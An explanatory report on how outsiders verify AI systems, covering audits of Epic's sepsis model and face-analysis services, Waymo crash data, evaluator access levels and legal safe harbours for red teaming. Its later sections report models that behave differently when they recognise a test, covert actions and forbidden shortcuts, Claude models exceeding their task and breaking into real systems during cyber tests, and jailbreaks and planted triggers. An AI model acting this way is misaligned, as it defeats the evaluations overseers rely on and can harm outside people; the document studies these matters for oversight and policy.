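Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to many American hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

Epic reported an area under the curve (AUROC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1.

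In a study published in June 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan compared the scores with what happened to patients in about 38,500 stays at the university's hospitals. As Fierce Healthcare reported, the AUROC was 0.63. At the hospitals' chosen threshold, the model flagged 18% of patients but missed 67% of those who developed sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition. Even its correct alerts were often of little help, because doctors had already started treating most of those patients. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 who had not received antibiotics in time.

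Epic replied that the researchers had not tuned the model to local patients and had used a low threshold, which produces more false alarms. The threshold can't explain the gap in AUROC, because AUROC doesn't depend on it, but the lack of tuning might explain part of the gap. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, Epic also objected that the researchers had defined sepsis differently and overlooked two published studies of the model.

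The definition of sepsis probably matters most. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong on its own terms, but considered its definition, based on billing codes, imprecise and of little clinical use. Timing is a related problem, because the model used antibiotic orders as an input, and a doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already. In a later study of 77,000 patients, described by the University of Michigan (2024), the model looked accurate when researchers included predictions made after treatment had begun, by which time clinicians already suspected sepsis.

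Epic released a new version in 2022 with a standard clinical definition of sepsis and the option of training on each hospital's own data. The Michigan study may not have prompted the change, because Epic said it had begun work on the new version in February 2021, four months before the study came out (Becker's Hospital Review, *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*).

The new version has since passed an outside test. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, with the old model running silently for comparison. The new model's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The old model's ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and it did worse at every site.

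Most alerts are still false. When the threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The study also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against relying on the score in that period. These patients accounted for 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old version, while 95 were using the improved one.

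### Whether naming companies makes them improve

The best-known attempt to measure a public audit's effect concerns software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They could only send in photographs and read the answers. The services made almost no mistakes on lighter-skinned men but misclassified up to one in three darker-skinned women.

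The usual test sets contained few darker-skinned women, so an overall accuracy figure hid the systems' errors on them. The companies could have found these errors quickly themselves by testing on more photographs of darker-skinned women.

All three companies released new versions within seven months. Deborah Raji and Buolamwini then repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named.

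| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

This is fairly good evidence that naming companies gets them to improve. The three named companies improved a lot in a short time, while the two others, Amazon and Kairos, did about as badly as the named ones had before. But nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos the first time, so they may have improved too, from an even worse start. Amazon objected that the researchers had used an outdated version of its service. IBM had reported an error rate of about 3.5% from its own replication, far below the 17% the outsiders measured. The two tests used different photographs and may have used different settings, but the gap is a good reason to retest a product after its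 maker announces a fix.

The improvement may also have been narrow. *Saving Face* (2020), a later audit of face-analysis services, found that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest disparities in guessing sex, the task on which researchers had publicly audited both. The paper suggests that public audits may push companies to fix only the tasks that auditors test. If so, auditors who want broad improvement should keep changing which tasks they test.

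### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's driverless cars are the clearest case of a system that has done well against a real-world baseline. They reportedly crash less often than human drivers would on the same kinds of roads.

In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1 Million Miles* (2024), Kusano and colleagues counted 0.6 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, against 2.8 for human drivers in the same cities. That is about 80% fewer, but the figure is based on only roughly 4 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 20. A second peer-reviewed paper, published in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles, enough to compare types of crash separately. It found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions than human drivers would have had. Deaths were still too rare to compare, because Americans suffer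 a little over one road death per 100 million miles, and human drivers would be expected to cause fewer than one over that distance.

These papers' authors work for Waymo, so the papers are not independent tests. Outsiders can still check much of them using federal crash reports and the police records that supply the human baseline. But the mileage figures come from Waymo, so outsiders would find it harder to detect inflated mileage than hidden crashes, which they could look for in the federal data.

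The human baseline is the weakest part of the comparison. Drivers often don't report minor crashes to the police, while Waymo has to report even small ones, so comparing all crashes would be unfair to Waymo. Human drivers also cover roads and weather that Waymo avoids. The researchers tried to match the areas where the cars operate and focused on injuries, which people report more consistently.

Insurance claims are a second source of evidence that doesn't depend on police reports. In a joint 2024 study, Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo's cars had two claims for bodily injury, where human drivers would have had about 26. Swiss Re's figures for human drivers came from its own claims data, which Waymo had no part in collecting. Because the results from the two sources are similar, a quirk in either one is much less likely to explain them.

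### A proof that anyone can check

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that he had found the proof with Claude. It was 17 million lines long, too long for any person to read.

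Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check every step, so nobody had to read it in full. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, regardless of whether a person or an AI system wrote it, or why. People still have to confirm that the final line states the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof adds no assumptions, but this means reading a few pages instead of millions of lines. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran separate computer checks for *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and confirmed both this proof and a later version of only 76,000 lines.

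The outsiders could check the whole proof without access to Claude or any information from Anthropic about how the model works, because the proof contains everything that bears on whether the theorem is true. Outsiders can check very few AI products this way. A chatbot's advice to an asthma patient, for example, doesn't contain the facts needed to tell whether it was right.

Lean can't confirm how Alpöge and Claude found the proof. Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Outsiders have to rely on accounts from the people involved or on Anthropic's records to learn how much of the work the model did, or how many attempts failed first.

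### What each check needed

Testers used very different material in these cases, and the failures had been there for very different lengths of time.

| Case | What outsiders needed | Time before the failure became public | Could the developer have found it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| News answers | The public products, and journalists who knew the stories | Unclear | Partly; checking local news in 14 languages takes local knowledge |
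| ChatGPT Health | The public product, and doctors to set the right answers | Under seven weeks from launch | Yes |
| Epic's first sepsis model | Risk scores, treatment times and patient outcomes | About three years | Only with more hospitals' records |
| Guessing sex from photographs | The ability to query the services, and a balanced set of photographs | Unclear; the services were already on sale | Yes, cheaply |
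| Waymo | Crash reports, mileage and a human baseline | No failure found | Does not apply |
| Riemann hypothesis | The proof and a free program | No failure found | Does not apply |

Failures that anyone can see in a model's replies can be found quickly. The failures of Epic's tool took years to find because only hospitals could compare its scores with patients' records. Hospitals had both all along, but many install such tools without checking them on their own patients.

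In most of these cases the developer had the means to find the fault. OpenAI, for example, works with more than 260 physicians and already had an evaluation that covered emergencies. The outside testers mainly differed in what they counted as a correct result. Epic had judged its model against billing codes, while the Michigan team judged it against the needs of a doctor at the bedside. The makers of the face software had looked at overall accuracy, while Buolamwini and Gebru measured it for each combination of skin colour and sex. A developer may still miss this kind of fault if it tests its product more thoroughly but only against its own standard.

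### Which results get published

These cases don't show that most AI systems fail when outsiders test them, because researchers tend to test products they already doubt, and journals and newspapers prefer striking results. Suppose outsiders test 100 systems and 10 fail badly. If all 10 failures are published but only 10 of the 90 passes are, half of the published tests will report a failure, five times the true rate.

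Published results can also be biased in a model's favour. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) covers 22 outside studies of Epic's prediction models and warns that unfavourable results may be less likely to be published. A hospital that has just paid for a tool may be reluctant to report that it works badly. Companies also choose what to publish, and a laboratory can announce that its model proved a famous theorem without listing the problems the model failed to solve.

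One partial remedy is to look at every test of a kind, not just the famous one. Patel and colleagues could pool results for five of Epic's models. The model that predicts whether a patient will deteriorate had an AUROC of 0.79, almost the same as the 0.80 from Epic's own tests. Three others, including the first sepsis model, clearly fell short of Epic's figures. The fifth, which predicts missed appointments, scored 0.62 against Epic's 0.77, but Epic had given no margin of error. Overall, the models did better than the sepsis results alone would suggest, though worse than a buyer would hope. Accuracy also varied so much between hospitals that the average is a poor guide to how a model will perform at any one of them.

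Other studies of medical AI have found lower rates of under-triage. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested chatbots on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk answers (8%), compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* reviewed earlier studies, in which under-triage ranged from 2% to about 17%, and no study reported a serious injury or death attributable to the tools. These studies defined under-triage in different ways and none tested ChatGPT Health, so they don't refute the 52% figure, but they suggest that it is unusually high.

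*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) describes a test with 112 written cases. The chatbots under-triaged emergencies at a low rate, 23 times in all, but every one of those answers came with a "high" confidence rating. Nearly all the correct answers did too, so a user could not have used the rating to tell which answers were wrong.

Pooling published studies leaves out unpublished studies and systems that nobody tested. To estimate how often AI systems fail, researchers would have to choose which systems to test without regard to the likely result. They could, for example, draw 40 at random from the more than 400 in the Canadian government's public register, announce the tests in advance and publish all 40 results.

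## What each level of access can verify

If researchers drew 40 AI systems at random and could only send them questions, they could measure how often each one answered incorrectly. They couldn't rule out that one of the systems could help someone make a weapon, because that requires closer access to the model. They also couldn't tell whether the systems' users came to less harm than the year before, because no model contains a record of what happened to the people who used it.

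### The model, information about it, and time

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things a company can grant separately: access to the model, information about it, and time for testing.

Access to the model varies in depth. With black-box access, a tester can send inputs and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal values, such as the probability it gives each candidate for the next word. With white-box access, the tester can inspect and change everything, including the weights (the numbers that training produces) and the activations (the numbers the model computes while producing a reply). Information about the model includes its training data, the company's own test results and the details of its safeguards.

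Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) make the best-known argument that queries are not enough, in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Queries can show that a fault exists, but they can't show that none does, because there are far too many possible inputs to test. For example, an auditor checking whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics can compare its replies to self-described liberals and conservatives, but may never try the topic on which it panders. An auditor who can read the model's activations can train a simple program to guess the user's politics from them. If the program does no better than chance, the activations probably don't contain the information about the user's politics that the model would need to pander. This is stronger evidence than many harmless replies, though the program may have failed only because it was too simple. Casper and colleagues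 acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit because such access tests the system that people actually use, works for any design and makes tests easy to repeat. The ChatGPT Health study, for example, would have gained little from access to the weights, because the hard part was deciding what advice was right.

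Charnock and colleagues combine the three parts into access levels, AL1 to AL3. They wanted to spell out what "appropriate" access means, because an EU code of practice calls for it without defining it.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries, including to versions without safety training or filters, with the model's written reasoning visible | Token probabilities, control over how the model picks words, further training on the tester's own data | Activations, full access to the safety filters, unrestricted methods of further training |
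| Training data | Topics included and left out | Nothing | A detailed breakdown, and how the company selected the data |
| Internal tests | The company's statements about its results | A detailed description of the methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Safeguards | A list, their design and their measured performance | Nothing | Filter thresholds, safety training data, rules for staff access |
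| Time | At least 20 business days | No extra time | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Step changes, or a release that depends on the result |

Even AL1 provides far more access than a customer gets, and many official testers don't get all of it. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, a quarter of the time in the table. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators rarely if ever receive training data, model internals or even basic documentation, and that developers decide what access to give. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model, one whose weights the company keeps private.

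Deeper access can partly make up for a lack of time. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question with a dangerous "yes" 0.2% of the time. A tester who can only read replies needs about 1,500 for a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once, while one who can also read the model's probabilities for each answer may see the 0.2% in a single reply. But some faults stay hidden however long testers query the model, such as a trigger phrase that someone has planted in the training data to change the model's behaviour.

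With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones. But over a longer period, the company may keep changing the model and release a different version from the one they tested.

### Which claims need which access

| Claim | What an outsider needs to check it | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| "This product gives wrong medical advice" | Queries to the product, and doctors to judge the answers | How many users get that advice |
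| "This model lacks a dangerous ability" | Versions without safeguards, further training, preferably activations, and several weeks | Whether a better tester would have found it |
| "Our safeguards block misuse" | The filters, their error rates and permission to attack them | Attacks that nobody has thought of |
| "Our internal tests found no problem" | Full reports and transcripts, and the same model version | Whether the tests were any good |
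| "The model never saw the test questions in training" | The training data | Paraphrases that a search would miss |
| "Harm fell last year" | Usage data for both years, and evidence of what happened to users | How much of the fall was due to the product |

It is hard to tell from a public chatbot whether the underlying model has a dangerous ability. If a tester asks for help with a biological weapon and the chatbot refuses, the model may lack the information, it may have been trained to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked the reply. Testing a version without refusals or filters helps distinguish these explanations. If that version fails too, the tester may have asked badly, so the next step is to train it further on related material and see whether the ability appears. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely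 undid a model's safety training.

If the ability still doesn't appear, the claim that the model lacks it is stronger but not proven. Testers can honestly report only that skilled people with a certain level of access tried for a certain number of weeks and failed to produce it. Readers need to know the level of access and the number of weeks to judge how strong that evidence is.

Deeper access to a model hardly helps to verify a claim that harm fell, because the model's weights are the same whether ten people use it or a billion. Verifying that claim depends on usage data, such as the traffic behind OpenAI's self-harm figures, which only OpenAI can see. Even AL3, the highest level of access, doesn't include usage logs, because Charnock and colleagues designed the levels for tests of dangerous abilities.

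### When a model recognises a test

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, it will look safer in tests than it will be in use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that in 96% of runs in one AISI pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation. This figure does not measure how often doing so changed the model's behaviour. The Chinese news site ifeng summarised the AISI publication in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

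Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) that outsiders now need white-box access to detect it. The paper describes an experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. When they removed passages about being in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Ordinary customers couldn't have run this experiment because they can't edit a model's reasoning.

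Reading a model's reasoning is not enough either. In 6.5% of cases, Anthropic found signs in Claude Mythos Preview's activations that the model was treating the situation as a test, but the model wrote this down in only 0.8%. Apollo Research wants evaluators to have the raw reasoning, the activations, versions with fewer safeguards and the ability to train the model further. It also wants them to have the equivalent of any tool the company's own testers use, unless the company can show that evaluators don't need it. Apollo would benefit from these proposals, but the o3 result is a good reason to take them seriously.

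The effect of test recognition on behaviour seems to vary between models. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models' remarks about being in a test had little effect on their behaviour. But in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a researcher writing as peralice added a line to one task saying that it was part of a benchmark, and Claude Fable 5.2 then took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of runs, down from 34%. The rate for the previous version hardly changed (57% and 53%). The researcher calls this single-task result very tentative.

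That experiment needed only queries. It shows how a model responds to an explicit label, but not whether the model had already guessed whether it was being tested. Checking that requires access to the model's internals. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple program could distinguish test prompts from real ones using the activations of all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7. Some of that may come from differences in wording between the two sets of prompts, and a difference in a model's activations doesn't necessarily affect its behavior.

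For closed models, outsiders must rely on what the developer chooses to measure. Anthropic examined the internals of Mythos 5.2 and reported that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Outsiders can't work this out from the published report.

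### Models that anyone can download

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power has white-box access to a copy that never changes. Researchers could rerun a 2026 test on the same file in 2030 without asking permission, even if the developer had retired the model.

Microsoft organised a letter supporting open weights in July 2026, and 235 companies signed it. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, quotes its argument that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", while a broad community can examine open ones and find their weaknesses. Some signatories, such as Nvidia and Amazon, have an interest in this conclusion because they make money from the chips and computing power that open models run on, but the point about testing is right.

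A result from a downloaded copy applies only to that copy, and a public service may run something different under the same name, as Gao and colleagues found with Llama models. Publishing the weights doesn't reveal the training data. No single organisation has complete usage logs for an open model, so it is harder to tell whether harm from the model is rising or falling than it would be for a closed one.

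Releasing a model's weights also can't be undone, even if testers find a dangerous ability a month later, so the most important tests of an open model have to happen before release. At that stage, outsiders need the developer's permission, just as they do for a closed model. Three days after the letter, Anthropic responded with a warning about cyberattacks and biological attacks, though it said it had never advocated a ban on open weights. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it has an interest too.

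### Models open only to selected users

In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organisations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. The company said the model was too powerful for general release. The restriction protected people if the company was right, but it also prevented almost everyone from checking that claim.

The public had to rely on reports from those with access. The most useful came from AISI, which neither built the model nor sells it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks, which supports Anthropic's account. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that about a month later AISI tested a newer version, which completed one simulation in 6 of 10 attempts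 and another, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. By then, anyone relying on the first report would have underestimated the model.

Three successes in 10 attempts show that the model can complete the task, but they are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. More attempts would narrow that range. Another team could run them on a public model, but only AISI or another approved tester could run them on Mythos Preview.

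Outsiders can later check some claims about a restricted model. Anthropic's Logan Graham said the selected organisations had used it to find many thousands of serious software flaws, by their own estimate. Once a flaw is fixed and public, other security researchers can judge how serious it was, but they still can't tell how many false alarms the model raised.

Models that a company uses only internally are even harder for outsiders to assess. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers both released and unreleased models and has a section on redactions. It gives outsiders some information, but they cannot query the unreleased models or see what the company removed.

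### The case for limiting access

A company that refuses access can grant it later, but it can't undo the theft of a model's weights. Anyone who copies the weights gets a model that may have cost enormous sums to build, and can run it without the developer's safeguards. Each additional person with access, even an honest one, is another possible route for thieves, including state-sponsored ones.

A leak of this kind has happened before. In February 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

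Tests of dangerous abilities also carry risks, because they often require a version of the model with its safeguards off. In 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual protections. In 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond its task and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A small nonprofit without AISI's specialist staff and government backing would probably find such a test harder to contain. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI says it paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet controls and began to monitor tests as they run. It resumed most of its testing around the end of September, with further work to do.

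Companies also have trade secrets to protect, such as how they select data and train models, which can be very valuable to a competitor. An evaluator who works for several companies may carry ideas from one to another without meaning to.

Users' privacy is the strongest reason to restrict usage logs. A person who told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts didn't agree to let a university read the conversation, even with the name removed. Unfortunately, these logs would also be the best evidence of whether people are coming to harm.

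Finally, supervising outsiders takes staff time, because someone has to set up accounts, answer questions, prepare documents and check that nothing leaks. The people who can do this would often otherwise be working on the company's own safety tests. A month of outside testing can also delay a release.

These are good reasons for safeguards, but they don't all support keeping outsiders away. Casper and colleagues point out that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass knowledge to competitors, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another. Outside scrutiny can also expose containment failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude broke into real systems because a partner's misconfigured test had connected it to the internet. Anthropic's first search found three of them, and the company came across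 the records that led to the fourth while assembling files for METR, an outside evaluator.

### RUSI's matrix of access and risk

The most detailed attempt to match these risks to kinds of access comes from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some of them from AI companies. It presents a matrix with eight kinds of access and eight columns of risk. The table shows five of those columns, with a dash where the matrix gives no rating.

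| Kind of access | Theft of the model | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts its purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Medium | – | High | Low | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | – | Medium | High | – |
| Changing internals | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
| Settings and hidden instructions | – | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | Medium | Low | High | – |
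| Test data and results | – | Low | Medium | High | – |
| Tools and connected systems | – | – | Medium | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

"High" means that the attack would be much harder without that kind of access, not that the attack is likely. Even queries can contribute to theft, because a competitor can train a new model on a large number of replies. Changing a model's internals is the riskiest kind of access overall, which makes sense because a tester who can only read them can't plant anything in them.

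The matrix is more useful as a checklist than as a measurement. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and some of the threats hypothetical. Most of their real examples involve criminals, employees or contractors, so they are weak evidence of how often evaluators cause leaks. Hurel and colleagues also name queries and test data as the kinds of access with the lowest overall risk, although queries have one "High" rating and settings have none. The study covers only closed models, and Google supported it.

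The vocabulary is also unsettled. Hurel and colleagues adopt the labels AL1 to AL3 from Charnock and colleagues, but they put a model's raw reasoning and hidden instructions in AL2, while Charnock and colleagues put both in AL1. A company and an evaluator could therefore sign an agreement for "AL1 access" and expect different things.

For each risk, Hurel and colleagues propose technical, procedural and contractual remedies. Many are routine in computer security, such as accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what the task requires, and a duty to destroy data afterwards. These are easy to implement and would prevent some ordinary mistakes, but protecting the model while someone studies its internals is harder.

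One option is a controlled interface, where the evaluator's program runs on the company's servers and can use the model's internals, but the weights stay there. This would have prevented a leak like LLaMA's, where researchers received the weight files. However, some of the values an interface returns can be used to reconstruct parts of the model. For example, token probabilities can reveal the size of its internal layers. Casper and colleagues consider designing an interface that is both flexible and secure an open research problem. They also describe a variant where evaluators develop a test on a mock model, then submit it to run on the real one. This suits a planned test better than a search in which evaluators choose each step based on the last result.

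Another option is a secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer where a program can run without exposing the data inside. In principle, an evaluator could test a model there without seeing its weights, and the company wouldn't see the test questions. According to Charnock and colleagues, these tools probably need to become more efficient at large computations before companies can rely on them at scale, and every party still has to be online at the same time.

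A company can also bring evaluators to a secure room on its premises, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites. This allows the most flexible work, and some companies have even placed assessors inside their organisations. But visitors have to travel, and without legal backing a company may find it harder to enforce its rules on them than on its own staff.

Some measures that protect the company weaken the test. Hurel and colleagues recommend that companies log and review evaluators' sessions, which helps detect theft. But reviewing the sessions also lets the company see the test questions, which it could then train its model to answer. An independent body could hold the logs and open them only after a suspected breach, though someone would have to fund this.

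The matrix has no row for usage logs, so it doesn't cover the records needed to check whether harm decreased. Leaked conversations would hurt the users who wrote them, while stolen weights mainly hurt the company and the victims of later misuse. For chatbot logs, a secure facility that releases only totals is probably a better starting point than rules designed to protect weights.

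## Rules that let researchers in or keep them out

To find out whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice to people in crisis, a tester has to pose as one of them and ask for it. The tester needs no more access than any other customer, but the terms of service may forbid the test. Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues (2024) reviewed the policies of seven AI developers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited many methods researchers had used to find faults. The prohibited methods included jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals.

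The most likely penalty is a closed account. The team knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and, most often, the image-generation company Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had found that its product plagiarised existing images. Without refunds, suspensions soon cost hundreds of dollars, and bans on a user's credit card and email address make it hard to open a new account.

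These reports come from informal conversations with people who had gone ahead with their research. They can't show how often companies punish testers, or how many researchers never tried. Longpre and colleagues also say that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax.

### Contract, computer-misuse and copyright claims

Anyone who opens an account accepts a contract. If a user breaks it, the company can close the account and could in principle sue for its losses. A company that suffered only bad publicity from a test would probably struggle to prove any losses. Midjourney's terms were unusually blunt about users who knowingly infringe copyright and cost the company money: "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

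Computer-misuse law is more worrying because it can carry criminal penalties. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. It is unclear how this applies to a paying customer who types a clever prompt. In 2022 the Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue, and testing a model for bad medical advice may not count as security research. OpenAI has already alleged in court that the *New York Times* in effect hacked ChatGPT to gather evidence for its copyright lawsuit.

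The copyright risk comes from Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which generally prohibits bypassing a technical lock on a copyrighted work, including software. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the US Copyright Office. One already covers good-faith security research. In the round that ended in 2024, researchers asked for another to cover AI. In *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024), the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection for researchers, wanted this exemption to extend beyond security and safety, so that tests for discrimination or inaccuracy could also qualify. NTIA, the federal agency that the Copyright Office must consult, supported the idea.

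The Copyright Office recommended in *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) that AI researchers be refused an exemption from the DMCA's anti-hacking rules, and the Librarian of Congress agreed. The Office stressed that it was not judging the value of the research. In Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, a Copyright Office official said an exemption would not have solved the problems the researchers described.

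The Copyright Office's reasoning helps testers more than its refusal suggests. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Office concluded that three common practices don't in themselves violate Section 1201: using jailbreak prompts, opening a new account after a ban, and getting around limits on how fast a user can send requests. A company that threatened a copyright claim over any of these would have a weak case. But a tester who breaks encryption to check a product for bias is still at risk, and the decision doesn't affect contract or computer-misuse claims.

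The next review is under way. An exemption that the Office refused in 2024 can't be renewed, so supporters had to file a new petition by 24 August 2026. In *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the U.S. Copyright Office says it intends to recommend renewing all but one existing exemption and has sorted the requests for new or wider ones into ten classes. Protection for AI research could come only through one of those classes. Supporters' comments are due on 7 December 2026 and opponents' on 22 February 2027. The renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

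### The safe-harbour proposal

Companies can act without a change in the law by promising not to use the rights they have. Longpre and colleagues proposed two such promises, one about lawsuits and one about accounts.

Under the legal promise, a company would not sue anyone who tests its systems in good faith and follows its published rules. It would treat the test as authorised under computer-misuse law, make no claim under Section 1201, and waive any terms of service that prohibit the research. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would say publicly that the work was in good faith.

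Under the technical promise, a company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts. It would let anyone it suspended appeal, and would restore the account if the research proved legitimate. It would also run an access programme with independent review of applications, and could not reject research because it went against the company's interests.

In return, researchers would test only the systems the company had listed, report faults promptly, and avoid disrupting the service or invading anyone's privacy. If they came across other people's data, they would stop, report it, and delete their copies. They would keep the details of a fault confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

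That delay makes sense for a fault that attackers could exploit, because the company gets time to fix it. It makes less sense when a model gives ordinary users bad advice, because they could protect themselves if they knew. The Mount Sinai team published its results on ChatGPT Health less than seven weeks after the product's launch, and a 90-day wait would have left patients uninformed for longer. The delay can also outlast the model, since Anthropic may retire a model on 60 days' notice.

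The legal promise would cover anyone who followed the rules, whatever their job. For the technical promise, the paper outlines a stricter system in which researchers register their institution, topic and dates in advance. If the company's software flagged an account, staff would check for a matching registration and could suspend the account if there was none. This would be quick to operate but would favour universities and established research groups. A journalist, or an artist like the one Midjourney suspended, might not qualify.

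Generating some kinds of image is a crime in many places, even when done to test a filter. No company can promise immunity from prosecution, so protection for that work would have to come from governments.

### What companies have changed

In early 2024, none of the seven developers offered researchers full protection. Several had safe harbours for traditional security research, such as finding a way into someone else's account, but these didn't cover research into harmful replies. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide alone whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which makes the protection much less reassuring to researchers whose findings embarrass the company.

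A year later, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) named OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* as the only three companies with some protection for research beyond security. A 2026 survey of reporting systems has since included Google's bug bounty, which pays people for reporting flaws.

| Company | Position in early 2024 | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safe harbour for security research, widened after the company read a draft of the proposal | Covered "model issues research" and some academic safety research by February 2025 |
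| Anthropic | Safe harbour for security research, with the company as sole judge of good faith | Added rewards for new jailbreaks that work across high-risk subjects such as biological weapons |
| Cohere | Permission for stress tests if testers report harmful output, without an explicit legal promise | The same in February 2025 |
| Google | Bug bounty for security flaws | Bounty covers three of four kinds of prompt attack, with harmful content sent to other channels |
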